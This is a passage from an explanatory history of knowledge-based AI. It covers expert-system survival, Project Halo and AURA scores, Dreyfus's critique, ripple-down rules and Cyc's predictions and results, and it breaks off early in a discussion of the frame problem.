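PROSE's knowledge base described products in C-Classic, a restricted language that automatically detected many contradictions, often before anyone ran the program. Product experts could also read the descriptions with a little help, and they often corrected misunderstandings. But C-Classic could not express "not" and had no full version of "or". This caused Wright and colleagues no major problems in configuring telephone equipment, but it would be a serious restriction in many other fields.

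### How many systems survived

XCON was one of the best-known expert systems, so its history may not be typical. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) used telephone interviews to trace a substantial subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue. Between 1987 and 1992, most of these systems fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

Gill attributes the short lives of these systems mainly to users who didn't accept them, developers who left, trouble moving from development to maintenance, and changes in the company's priorities. Poor technical performance and failure to save money were generally not the cause, so the short lives are not good evidence of brittleness.

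Gill reasonably classes these as managerial problems, but two of them are hard to separate from how the knowledge was stored. When a developer leaves, the company loses what that person knew about why each rule has its particular conditions. And a system needs a new maintainer only if its knowledge goes out of date. A survival rate of a third also means little without a comparison, since companies abandon conventional software too. The survey is good evidence that working expert systems often didn't last, but much weaker evidence that hand-built knowledge was the reason.

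### The Halo Pilot

XCON's maintainers had to keep up with a changing field. Introductory chemistry hardly changes, and experts have already written it down in textbooks, so it should take much less work to encode. The Halo Pilot tested this in the early 2000s. It was the first stage of a plan by Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions across the sciences.

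Vulcan chose 70 pages of a college textbook covering part of the advanced placement (AP) chemistry syllabus, which American high-school students study to earn college credit. The material required long chains of reasoning but did not involve diagrams or uncertainty. Three teams took part. SRI International worked with Boeing and the University of Texas and built on a library of general concepts, Cycorp used part of Cyc, and the German company Ontoprise started from scratch.

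The project lasted six months, and the teams had four of them to build their knowledge bases. Vulcan then locked the finished programs away on its own servers and released an exam of 100 new questions, with 168 separately marked parts. The teams spent two weeks translating the questions into their formal languages, and a panel checked that the translations had neither lost information nor added any. Three chemistry professors marked the answers and, separately, the explanations that the programs printed in English. Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004), in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, report these average scores:

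| Team | Correctness | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% |

A score of 49 percent, higher than Vulcan had expected, corresponds roughly to a 3 on the AP scale of 1 to 5, which earns course credit at many good universities. Unlike the programs, however, students are tested on the whole syllabus, and nobody translates the questions for them. SRI's program scored 70 percent on the multiple-choice questions, 42 percent on questions that required detailed answers, and 35 percent on free-form questions, some of which Vulcan had deliberately placed slightly beyond the syllabus. Cycorp lost some marks because its program, when it couldn't prove any of the five options, tried to rule out the wrong ones and sometimes returned several letters, which earned nothing.

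Ontoprise's results show how misleading testing and repair can be. The team's first version, written from the textbook, could handle about 30 percent of Vulcan's sample questions. The engineers refined it until it could handle about 70 percent, but it then scored 44 percent on the exam. The two measures aren't identical, but some of the improvement clearly applied only to the sample questions.

The SRI team spent 28 person-months on its 70 pages of the textbook. Chemists spent six of these condensing the pages into 35 pages of terms and laws, and knowledge engineers spent fifteen encoding the result. The other seven were spent designing the basic representations and writing the English explanations. Some of the 150 laws needed as many as 40 rules each. Each team's estimated cost was about $10,000 per page, so a 1,000-page textbook would cost about $10 million.

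Friedland, Allen and colleagues (2004), in *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems*, describe a common list of failure types that the project drew up to compare where the three systems went wrong. In SRI's case, Barker and colleagues put much of the blame on knowledge engineers who didn't know chemistry. They had written, for example, that only positively charged ions can be Lewis acids (substances that accept a pair of electrons), which any chemist knows is false. They had also assumed that any question asking for an ionic equation was about chemicals in solution, but one on the exam was about a chemical heated to 300°C. The skin-disease program diagnosed a car because of the same kind of unstated condition.

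Some failures had nothing to do with chemistry. One question asked for the difference between the 3 in front of a formula and the subscript 3 inside it. SRI's knowledge base represented the two as different concepts, but nobody had recorded how they differed, and the program had no way to work it out. Some of Cycorp's explanations ran to more than 16 pages, and the professors complained about how long they took to get to the point.

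### Letting the subject experts write

If knowledge engineers make mistakes because they don't know the subject, one remedy is to have subject experts enter the knowledge themselves. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes the next stage, a system called AURA that let biologists, chemists and physicists do this. They drew diagrams, linking "cell" to "ribosome" with "has part", for instance, and AURA translated them into logic. Knowledge engineers had prepared a library of general concepts and a fixed set of relations, and only they could add a new relation. The subject experts needed about 20 hours of training. The people who asked the questions needed four, mainly to learn a simplified form of English that AURA could process.

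In the first results, the best-prepared biology knowledge base scored 47 percent on all the questions its author hadn't seen in advance, and the chemistry one scored only 18 percent. The chemist had fitted the knowledge too closely to a set of practice questions, and AURA couldn't store the step-by-step procedures that some exam questions required. In the pilot, the problem in chemistry had been blamed on the knowledge engineers, but removing them didn't solve it.

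Gunning and colleagues also measured how the biology score depended on the hours spent entering knowledge, using a selected set of new questions that suited AURA's abilities.

| Author of the biology knowledge base | Hours of entry | Score on selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Newly trained biologist | 120 | 21% |
| The same biologist, continuing | 300 | 60% |
| Experienced AURA user | 120 | 60% |
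| Experienced AURA user | about 600 | 76% |

The newcomer caught up after 180 more hours, and said the extra time had given her a much better understanding of AURA and her own knowledge base. The experienced user gained far less from further work. Reaching 60 percent took two hours per percentage point, and going from 60 to 76 percent took 30 hours per point. The comparison is rough because it involves only a couple of people and the 120-hour version was a separate attempt at a knowledge base that already existed.

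The best result came from a team in India. Two knowledge engineers travelled to SRI for training and then taught three biologists, who divided up the syllabus while one person combined their work. They spent about as long in total as three newcomers working separately, and scored 75 percent on all the unseen questions. SRI's own expert scored 47 percent, though Gunning and colleagues warn that the conditions differed too much for a strict comparison. The result still suggests that much of the effort of entering knowledge depends on how people organise the work.

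### Dreyfus's explanation

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought better tools and better organisation would not solve the problem. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, he argued that expertise does not consist of rules. Beginners follow rules, as when a learner driver changes gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver changes gear by feel. The Dreyfus brothers described five stages, from novice to expert, in which people rely less on rules and more on recognising a situation as similar to others they have met. If an engineer asks experts for their rules, the experts can only go back to the ones they learned as beginners. A program built from those rules may become competent, but it won't match the experts.

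In one experiment, the chess master Julio Kaplan played at about five seconds a move while adding numbers read aloud to him at about one a second. He held his own against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan can't have been working through rules consciously, but a set of rules might still be able to choose equally good moves.

Dreyfus found better support in Feigenbaum's own writing. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck describe what happens when an engineer shows an expert a rule the expert has supplied. The expert agrees with it, but adds that anyone who has seen enough patients, or enough rocks, knows it isn't really true. At that point the knowledge may turn into thousands of special cases. Feigenbaum saw this as work to be done, but Dreyfus concluded that the work could never be finished.

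The knowledge engineers had a good answer to part of this. A rule only has to produce the right conclusion, which can be tested, even if it doesn't describe what goes on in the expert's head. In a blind comparison on meningitis, MYCIN did about as well as the best specialists, though on Dreyfus's account it should have remained clearly below them. Seeing a wrong answer can also lead experts to supply a great deal of knowledge that they could never have volunteered in an interview, as the technician did with the tape unit. Dreyfus made an exception for XCON because, he argued, configuring computers involves so many combinations that even the people who do it well work by rules.

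On Dreyfus's own view, XCON contained no intuitive expertise, yet it was among the most expensive rule bases of its time to maintain. The knowledge in the Halo Pilot was already in print, and it still cost $10,000 a page to encode. Dreyfus may be right about why a physician or a geologist can't dictate a complete set of rules. But his account of intuition doesn't explain most of the measured cost, which came from changing products, interfering rules and engineers who misread a textbook.

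### Ripple-down rules

In the 1980s, Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney maintained an expert system that commented on thyroid tests. They noticed that experts justify a conclusion rather than report how they reached it, and that their reasons depend on who is asking and which alternative they have in mind. An expert who can't state a general rule for a diagnosis can usually say why two patients should get different diagnoses. Compton's group used this observation to develop ripple-down rules, a method that only requires experts to explain such differences.

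Suppose the program has a single rule, which an expert added when looking at patient A. The rule reports an underactive thyroid if the level of thyroid-stimulating hormone is high. Patient B also has a high level, so the program prints the same comment. But B already takes thyroid hormone tablets, and the expert wants the program to report that the dose may be too low.

1. The expert rejects the comment and types in the right one.
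2. The program finds the rule that produced the wrong comment, retrieves patient A, whose case is stored with that rule, and lists the ways in which A and B differ.
3. The expert picks the difference that matters, which is that B is taking the tablets.
4. The program adds a new rule with this condition as an exception to the old one, and stores B's case with it.

The expert adds an exception without editing the old rule, and the exception can apply only in cases where the old rule would have given its comment. Patient A, an earlier patient who lacks the feature that triggers the exception, is certain to get the same report as before. If a later patient shows that the exception is also wrong, the expert adds an exception to it. When no rule applies to a case, the expert adds a new rule at the end of the list. The expert never needs to see the whole structure, so the program doesn't need a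 knowledge engineer once it is running.

The method has worked on a large scale. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006), by Compton and others, reports on one pathology laboratory that added more than 16,000 rules in 29 months, or about 550 a month, while its programs interpreted six million cases. Pathologists wrote the rules as a small part of their normal duties.

Ripple-down rules largely deal with the interference between rules and make good use of what experts can say, but they do less about the other difficulties. The guarantee covers only stored cases, so a patient whose report was correct last year, but whose case nobody stored, may meet the new condition and get a different report this year. Because each exception belongs to one place in the structure, an expert may have to enter the same correction in several places. If the laboratory replaces a test with one that uses a different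 scale, the old rules remain, and experts have to override them case by case. Experts can also choose only among features that the program already records. If A and B differ because B has just recovered from a long illness, and the program has no field for that, someone has to add one first.

Above all, a correction begins only when a person notices a mistake. Until then, the program gives patient B the wrong comment without indicating any uncertainty. The method makes a program much easier to extend, which addresses McCarthy's first condition for brittleness, but for the second it relies on an expert to read the reports and notice mistakes.

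### Whether the cost per fact falls as a knowledge base grows

None of these projects measured how the effort of adding a fact changed as the knowledge base grew, so the evidence is indirect. The clearest reduction came between the two stages of Project Halo. SRI spent 28 person-months encoding 70 pages of chemistry, or about 64 hours a page, assuming 160 working hours a month. The Indian team encoded biology at roughly eight hours a page, if the 120 hours allowed to each of three newcomers are a fair estimate of its total time. But that estimate excludes the years spent building AURA and its library, and the subjects were different. The saving also came from better tools and training, so it doesn't show that later pages of a syllabus take less time to encode than earlier ones.

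Within a single knowledge base, the evidence suggests the opposite. The experienced AURA user spent about fifteen times as much per percentage point after the first 60. Because this measures spending per correct answer, it could mean either that facts became harder to add or that each additional fact answered fewer questions. At XCON, if about half the rules changed every year regardless of how many there were, the annual work would have grown in step with the rule base, from about 375 changes at 750 rules to 3,100 at 6,200. Soloway and colleagues reported that the effort per change was rising too. The pathology laboratory's figures suggest that ripple-down rules can keep additions easy, but its experts were still adding hundreds of rules a month after more than two years.

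Adding knowledge could still take less work if engineers could reuse what was already there, so that someone encoding chemistry would not have to explain what a liquid is. The SRI team got some benefit from reuse, estimating that 10 to 20 percent of its chemistry knowledge base came from its existing library. Cycorp should have gained far more because its knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of the other two, but it could not demonstrate any measurable advantage from the additional knowledge, and its program was the slowest of the three. Four months may have been too short for its engineers to find and use what they had, but the time spent finding it is also part of the work of adding a fact.

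## Cyc: the attempt to write down common sense

In 1984 Douglas Lenat set out to build the store of general knowledge that he thought expert systems lacked. He called the project Cyc, short for "encyclopedia". It spent its first ten years at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and then continued at a separate company, Cycorp. Copeland (1997), in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, called Cyc the most severe test to date of the idea that giving a machine explicit statements to reason with can make it intelligent.

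Lenat hypothesised that expert systems are brittle because they have no general knowledge to fall back on when their specialised rules don't cover a case. He thought a large enough body of general knowledge would cure the brittleness and also ease the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, because new facts are easier to add to a program that already has many related ones. Lenat, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd published the plan in 1985. They included a timetable and numerical targets, and discussed what they would conclude if they missed them.

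### One remedy for two problems

Lenat's team illustrated the cure for brittleness with the medical interview rule, which takes a patient's "yes" at face value. Instead of leaving maintainers to add exceptions one at a time, Cyc would work them out from what it already had:

1. When the expert types in the rule, Cyc asks what each unfamiliar term means. The expert browses the knowledge base and indicates that asking something in an interview is a kind of querying.
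2. The knowledge base already describes querying as communication in both directions, combined with an act of remembering. It also lists what these need in order to succeed. The speaker must want to convey the message, the listener must be able to understand it, and the memory must be accurate.
3. To find out how the interview could fail, the program negates each of these conditions.

This gives six exceptions. The patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or not wanted to give it. The doctor may have misunderstood the reply, misremembered what it meant or not really wanted to ask. The program can mark the last as unlikely, because the knowledge base describes patients as people doctors serve.

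No medical expert had to think of these exceptions. They follow from facts about conversation and memory that would apply equally well to a rule about police interviews. However, the list of exceptions has no natural end. Lenat and his co-authors point out that the patient might be deaf or the room noisy, and that one can always examine each step in more detail.

The same knowledge was supposed to make it faster to add more. An expert adding an entry for patients could copy the one for students, since both are people who receive a service, and change whatever differs. A program with a hundred thousand entries probably has one close enough to copy, while a program with a few hundred may not. The team also hoped that Cyc would find analogies by itself. If the knowledge base treated medicine as a kind of warfare and had a rule about infiltrators who undermine an enemy from within, Cyc could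 suggest a medical counterpart and fill in most of it.

### The plan of 1985

Lenat's team used a one-volume desk encyclopedia as its guide to the breadth of human knowledge. Such a book has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. The team estimated that these fall into about 400 kinds, counting two articles as the same kind if someone could easily write the second by copying and editing the first. The articles on lions and tigers are the same kind, for example, but those on cheese and cheesemaking are not.

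The researchers would encode one article of each kind themselves. From 1988 to 1993, 10 to 50 lightly trained people would then add the remaining 99 percent. At one paragraph per person per day and about 200 working days a year, 30,000 articles would take 150 person-years.

The team's most informative prediction concerned the common-sense facts that each article takes for granted. In the autumn of 1985, each new article required dozens of new entries for such facts. The team expected this to fall to about 0.1 entries per article after the first few thousand articles. At that rate, the last 27,000 articles would need about 2,700 new entries. If the rate stayed at two dozen per article, they would need about 650,000. The prediction therefore assumed that a team could more or less finish writing down common sense.

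If the rate did not fall, the authors wrote, that would be an interesting finding about common sense, and they might have to organise the knowledge differently, perhaps by connecting it to simulations of the world. If they were not close to encoding the 400 sample articles after a few years, they would rethink the whole project. Their test for brittleness was less strict. They would connect Cyc to expert systems and see whether those systems improved, but if they didn't, the reason might be that Cyc was still too small, so a disappointing result could always be a reason to continue.

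### Encoding two sentences about Wellington

To encode a text, the team had to write down what its author had assumed as well as what the text stated. One of their examples, which came from McCarthy, was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader gathers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death, although neither sentence mentions it. A program can reach the same conclusions if it has facts such as these:

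- People react to an event only if they are aware of it and it matters to them.
- To be aware of an event, a person must be alive, and must either witness it or hear of it.
- Nobody can be in two places at once.
- A person's life is a single unbroken stretch of time.
- News about famous people travels widely, and is especially likely to reach their allies and enemies.

Wellington was saddened by Napoleon's death, so he knew of it and must have been alive afterward. Since he had only one life, he outlived Napoleon. If he was in England at the time, he was not on St. Helena, so he must have heard the news from someone. That is unsurprising, because the two men were famous enemies and Europe had regular communications.

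The team then asked why news of this kind travels. If Napoleon's barber had died on the island that day, nobody would expect Wellington to hear about it. They concluded that people pass on news because listeners are curious and speakers want to seem important. To explain these motives, they drew up a tree of human goals, with the preservation of the species, self-preservation and emotional well-being at the top. They called the tree incomplete and naive, but found it useful for explaining other passages. In their experience, such chains of explanation ended fairly quickly in basic facts about human motivation, economics and everyday physics.

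This is a lot of work for two sentences, but the facts are not specific to Wellington, and the plan depended on reusing them. Still, the facts explain only how Wellington knew of his enemy's death, not why it saddened him, when relief might seem more natural.

Single sentences were also ambiguous in ways readers don't notice. "Grebes have small wings" could mean the wings are short in centimetres, short for a water bird, or small for the grebe's body. The team counted six readings and created a separate relation for each. For the grebe article, they chose the one that compares the bird's proportions with those of other water birds.

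### What the team had to rebuild

The 1985 plan assumed that AI researchers already understood representation and inference well enough, and that nobody had yet done the work of writing down common sense. By the time of Lenat's 1995 report, the team had replaced much of the original design.

Cyc first stored its knowledge in frames. A frame is a record for one concept, with labelled slots. The frame for coke (the fuel), for example, had a colour slot containing "gray". A slot connects one thing to one value, so frames were awkward for statements about three things, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio". They were also awkward for "every married person married someone", for what one country believes another wants, and for comments on other statements in the knowledge base. The team therefore moved to a much richer language based on predicate logic, in which a statement can relate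 any number of things, including other statements.

The original version also gave every assertion a numerical certainty. The team dropped these numbers except where it had real statistics, and made most assertions true by default. When defaults conflict, the program collects the arguments on each side and compares them with the help of assertions that one thing is less likely than another. This makes it easier to see why the program reached a conclusion, but somebody still has to supply the likelihood assertions.

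The richer language made inference harder. An inference engine is complete if it can derive everything that follows from its knowledge base. No engine can be complete for a language as expressive as Cyc's, and even partial searches can be extremely slow. Lenat's team gave up completeness in return for expressiveness and speed, and added special methods for common patterns of reasoning. For example, to cover Cyc's roughly one thousand occupations, the team wrote one general assertion that occupations are mostly unconnected, plus about a thousand for the exceptions, such as "surgeons are doctors". This avoided storing a million rules such as "doctors are rarely plumbers".

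By Lenat's later count, Cyc had two specialised reasoning methods in 1986, 20 in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. In 2010 the team switched off the most general method because the system ran faster without it. As a result, it became harder to tell whether Cyc had failed to answer a question because the knowledge base lacked a fact, or because the program had stopped before combining the necessary facts that were already there.

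### Noses, hearts and microtheories

At first the team kept all assertions in one pool and tried to word each one so that it would hold in any context. This became unworkable because nearly every everyday truth is false in some circumstances. The team replaced the pool with microtheories, which are sets of assertions that hold under stated assumptions.

One of Lenat's examples is that you can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts. This assertion belongs to a context that assumes everyone involved is sighted, reasonably healthy and not a baby, and that there is enough light. Another context, for total darkness, contains the assertion that you cannot see anything. The two assertions would contradict each other if they were not kept in separate contexts.

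The program can also carry an assertion from one context into another if it adds, as conditions, any assumptions the two don't share. In the darkness context, the assertion about noses becomes "if there is enough light, you can see people's noses". Since there is no light, the program doesn't conclude that you can see them. Lenat compares the arrangement to a suit of armour, in which each plate is stiff but the joints make the suit flexible.

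Microtheories address one of the main reasons expert systems failed without warning. MYCIN's rules did not include the limits of their field, so the program could not check whether a case fell within them. In Cyc, the assumptions behind a microtheory are statements the program can reason about. If a microtheory about skin diseases stated that its subjects were living people, the program could infer that the microtheory did not apply to the rusty Chevrolet.

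What should happen is less clear when none of the existing contexts fits. Suppose the power fails during a heart operation, and a nurse shines a torch on the patient's open chest. The ordinary context implies that the surgeon can see people's noses but not their hearts. The darkness context implies that the surgeon can see neither, and a context for surgery might describe a brightly lit room. In fact, the surgeon can see the patient's heart and little else. To reach that conclusion, the program must determine that the torch makes the darkness context unsuitable, although most of the room is dark. It must then select which assertions to borrow from the surgery context, and determine which of their assumptions still hold. A microtheory can store the resulting assertions, but the program needs some other method to work out what they should be.

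The program can also check only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, and Lenat's own list for the nose example ends with "and so on". If nobody thought to add that people's faces are uncovered, the program will apply the assertion about noses in an operating theatre, where everyone is wearing a mask. The unstated condition is now missing from the list instead of the rule, but this is still an improvement, since correcting one list can repair every assertion that relies on it.

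Finding the right microtheory also takes time when there are many. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000, some 50 levels down in the hierarchy. In *Usability of Upper Level Ontologies*, Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran (2010) examined ResearchCyc, a version that Cycorp provided to researchers. They found the hierarchy hard to work out because every microtheory was listed directly under the most general one, even if it was also under an intermediate one. Even a trained specialist could need several minutes to decide where a new assertion belonged.

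### Predictions and results

By 1995 the project had used about 100 of the 150 person-years originally estimated, and Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written assertions. But the team had not encoded the encyclopedia. By 1990, when Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha published a midterm report, the team had decided to concentrate on what encyclopedias leave out because readers already know it. The 1995 report doesn't include the number of new common-sense entries needed per article, so it gives no direct result for the most informative prediction of 1985.

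The prediction that Cyc would eventually take over the work of adding knowledge has a clearer result. Lenat compared this to priming a pump. People would enter knowledge by hand until the program had enough to understand ordinary text, and then it would learn mainly by reading.

| Date | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A desk encyclopedia encoded by about 1993 | The team changed its aim to the knowledge that articles leave out |
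| 1990 | Enough knowledge by 1995 to start learning by reading | In 1995 Lenat still described this as approaching, with high hopes for the next ten years |
| 1991 | Reading overtakes hand entry at about 10 million facts | Cyc had 15 million assertions by 2015, and people were still checking each new one in 2023 |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | About 30 million by the early 2020s |

The third row is the most damaging to the hypothesis because Cyc passed the size Lenat had named and the predicted change didn't happen. A missed date, by contrast, could just mean that the work was slower than expected. The main obstacle was translating English into Cyc's formal language. In 2006, Panton and colleagues reported that a system for finding facts in text and having Cyc check them produced correct sentences about half the time, so a person had to read all of them.

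*Cyc* (Liu, 2025), an openly critical history of the project, puts the totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. These figures allow a rough check on whether knowledge became easier to add. The first 100 person-years produced about 10,000 assertions per person-year, and the next 1,900 produced about 15,000. The rate rose by only half over nearly 30 years, far too little to suggest that Cyc's existing knowledge was greatly speeding up the addition of more.

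The comparison is crude, since many later staff worked on software or for customers instead of entering knowledge. Lenat also considered the number of assertions a poor measure of progress, because one good generalisation can replace a million particular statements. Liu's own estimates of spending show a bigger improvement, from about $5 per assertion before 2010 to 70 cents after 2015. But by then Cycorp had turned to commercial projects, and it is easier to encode a company's written rules than to work out the common sense that everyone shares.

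Cycorp did make some kinds of entry much faster. For a terrorism database it built between 2004 and 2008, a lightly trained intelligence specialist could enter up to 100 assertions an hour by filling in forms. In the early years, the team had needed about 80 minutes to write and test a single general rule. But the year a group was founded is much simpler to record than a rule about how people react to news. The forms are therefore evidence that existing knowledge can speed up the entry of particular facts, but not that it speeds up the writing of common-sense rules.

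### What outsiders could test

The other half of the hypothesis was that general knowledge would make programs less brittle. There is little evidence on whether it did, because outsiders had few chances to test Cyc.

The best-known attempt took place in 1994, when the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited the project with a list of questions. *CYC: Building HAL* (Stoffer, 2000), a student paper that draws on Pratt's reports, includes some typical examples. One was to work out the difference in height between Tom and Harry from the differences between Tom and Dick and between Dick and Harry. Another was whether Tom could be taller than himself. Pratt never got the chance to put the list to Cyc. In Stoffer's account, Pratt found the system impressive as an experiment, but unstable and limited to a narrow range of behaviour, and decided that he had expected too much.

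A later mailing-list post, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, estimates that Cyc covered less than a third of what Lenat's optimistic reports had led Pratt to expect. By the time of the post, Cyc had 1.4 million assertions, about three times as many as during the visit, but according to the post, the increase probably would not have made a qualitative difference. All this evidence is second-hand and concerns one demonstration. It shows that Cyc was less capable in 1994 than its publicity suggested, but not how it would have answered Pratt's questions or how capable it was 20 years later.

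Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus observed in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Cyc is hard to evaluate partly because it has no single task. There is no obvious way to judge a store of general knowledge as one would judge a translation program by its translations. In the Halo Pilot, a rare public comparison, Cyc's much larger knowledge base gave it no measurable advantage on the chemistry exam.

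Cycorp's knowledge base later became the source of CycIC, a set of automatically generated questions for testing other AI systems. Ernest Davis (2020), in *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, examined the questions to learn about Cyc itself. One template, about whether an object would be damaged when it hit concrete, accounted for 247 of them. Davis concluded that Cyc had an enormous classification of things and their properties, and a haphazard collection of ways to reason about them. This is only indirect evidence, since questions that are easy to generate in bulk may not represent the best that Cyc could do.

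Critics also disagreed with the approach itself. Yuret (1996), in *The binding roots of symbolic AI*, thought Cyc had a respectable goal but an inadequate method, because it required explicit knowledge, a single uniform framework and deduction as the main form of reasoning. By then, the second and third criticisms applied less well than they would have in 1985. Cyc had several models of time in different microtheories and weighed arguments for and against a conclusion, but it still required explicit knowledge. Copeland found Cyc's solutions for substances, causality, the frame problem and inconsistent beliefs disappointing.

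Marcus, a sympathetic colleague, called Cyc awesome in scope but unwieldy in implementation in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, and thought its biggest problem from an academic point of view was that it was proprietary. The company had good commercial reasons for secrecy, but secrecy makes the lack of published successes weaker evidence of failure than it would be for an open project. It also makes the company's own successes hard to confirm.

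### The case for breadth

Lenat and Feigenbaum stated the idea behind Cyc in its most general form in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. Their breadth hypothesis is that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge, or drawing analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. This plausibly describes people, such as an engineer who tries switching a faulty circuit off and on, but it does not follow that writing the knowledge down can give a machine the same ability.

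Brian Cantwell Smith pressed this point in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*, a reply published in 1991 alongside a journal version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's essay. He objected that they had gone straight from broad claims about intelligence to a programme of data entry, without a theory of representation in between. He also argued that the content of a statement depends on the situation in which someone uses it, and that understanding comes from taking part in the world as well as describing it.

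Microtheories partly answer the argument about situations, since they let Cyc record the circumstances in which a statement holds. But someone or something still has to work out which circumstances apply. A surgeon in a dark operating theatre does this by looking around, while Cyc depends on a description that someone else supplies. Cyc's history doesn't settle whether a program must take part in the world to understand it. A program could conceivably lack Smith's kind of understanding and still be useful and reliable.

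The best evidence that Cyc was useful in practice comes from its commercial work. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that spotted a possible case of insider dealing. It found from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other and concluded that they knew each other. A compliance database is unlikely to include the rule that people who sit together get to know each other, so this is a fair example of general knowledge helping with a specialised task. In the same article, Michael Stewart, whose company Lucid was marketing Cyc, says that the team began each project by interviewing experts and studying the customer's documents. The builders of expert systems had worked in much the same way.

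Another project helped the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, find patients for medical studies. According to Lenat, the project required about 120,000 new assertions, or half a percent of the knowledge base, and 95 percent of the assertions that Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries were already there. If these figures are right, much of Cyc's knowledge carried over to a new field, far more than in the Halo Pilot. However, the figures come from the company, and nobody compared Cyc with a simpler system built only for cardiac records. Former employees, posting anonymously online, suspected that algorithms written for the customer did much of the work in such projects. Nobody has independently confirmed either account.

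The clinic's system also relied on its users. A researcher typed a request in restricted English, Cyc offered several formal fragments that might match it, and the researcher picked the correct ones. This design limits the damage from misunderstandings, but it means that, as with MYCIN, the system was dependable partly because a person could recognise when the program had misread the situation.

In *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), Cycorp continued to present Cyc as an alternative to systems that learn from data, arguing that machine learning finds correlations instead of causes, needs large amounts of data and cannot explain its results. Two years later, Lenat and Marcus were more conciliatory and proposed combining Cyc with large language models, which are fluent but not always correct, so that explicit knowledge and step-by-step reasoning could make the results trustworthy.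 They also acknowledged that the language models of 2023 were often better than Cyc at understanding English. Lenat had expected this ability to follow from enough hand-written common sense, but the models acquired it by training on huge amounts of text, without a hand-built knowledge base to start from.

When Lenat died in 2023, Cyc had been running for almost 40 years. As of 2025, Liu had found no evidence that it had reached the general intelligence Lenat had predicted. A language model could now help with the step that had held Cyc back by turning ordinary text into draft assertions. But in the process Lenat and Marcus describe, a person still checked whether each assertion was true by default, whether it was general enough, and which microtheory it belonged in. Faster translation would give people more assertions to check, and choosing a microtheory requires them to foresee when an assertion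 would be false.

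## The frame problem: saying what an action leaves unchanged

Cyc's builders spent most of their effort describing how the world is. A program that acts must also work out how the world will be after each action, and in the late 1960s researchers found this surprisingly awkward to do in ordinary logic. It is easy to state what an action changes, but the program also needs premises to conclude that anything else is unchanged, even that a block is still on the table. This is the *frame problem*. Unlike the difficulties of XCON and Cyc, it appears even in a world of two blocks, where there is hardly any knowledge to collect.

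### Situations, actions and fluents

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, described the problem using a notation called the situation calculus. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a situation in full, so a program has only some facts about it. When someone performs an *action* a in situation s, the situation that follows is written result(a, s). A *fluent* is a fact that can change over time, such as the colour of a block, so every statement of a fluent has to name the situation it applies to.

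Suppose a world contains two blocks, A and B, and two places to put them, a table and a shelf. In the starting situation, S0, the facts are:

- colour(A, red, S0) and on(A, table, S0)
- colour(B, green, S0) and on(B, shelf, S0)

A robot can paint a block or move it. One axiom states the effect of each action, for any block x, colour c, place p and situation s:

- colour(x, c, result(paint(x, c), s))
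- on(x, p, result(move(x, p), s))

The robot now paints block A blue, which leads to a new situation, S1. The painting axiom implies that A is blue in S1. Anyone would assume that A is still on the table, but the program can't infer this because no axiom connects a block's location in S1 with its location in S0. A statement follows from a set of axioms only if it is true in every conceivable world where the axioms are true, and these axioms are all true in a world where painting a block moves it to the shelf. The axioms don't imply that A has left the table either, so the program can't tell where A is. It also can't tell whether B is still green.

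McCarthy and Hayes ran into this gap while trying to prove that a person who looks up a number in the telephone book and dials it will get into conversation with someone who is at home. The proof failed because nothing implied that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. They repaired it by adding both as premises, which they admitted were ad hoc.

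Such a premise is called a *frame axiom*. For the painted block it is:

on(x, p, s) → on(x, p, result(paint(y, c), s))

In words, if block x is at place p, then it is still at p after someone paints any block y. With this axiom, the program can prove that A is on the table in S1.

### Counting the frame axioms

The two-block world may need eight frame axioms. It has two kinds of action and two kinds of fluent, which makes four combinations, and each can need one axiom for fluents that stay true and another for fluents that stay false. For example, if B is not on the table before the robot paints A, the program should be able to prove that B is not on the table afterwards. Even painting and colour need frame axioms, because painting A does not change the colour of B.

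Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, estimate that A actions and F fluents require about 2 × A × F frame axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a figure of almost A × F. By the first formula, a world of 20 actions and 100 fluents needs up to 4,000 frame axioms. If each action changes three fluents, 60 effect axioms describe the changes, and 3,880 frame axioms cover the 1,940 action-fluent pairs in which nothing changes. Each new action can require another 200 frame axioms, and each new fluent another 40.

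A computer can easily store 4,000 sentences (XCON had more rules than that), but somebody has to write them without leaving any out, and the program has to reason with them. To find the colour of a block after ten actions, it must prove for each action either that the colour changed or that it stayed the same. Carrying all 100 fluents through a ten-step plan takes 1,000 such proofs, almost all of which show that a fluent did not change. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational frame problem, which concerns writing the axioms, from the inferential one, which concerns reasoning with them.

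### The STRIPS shortcut

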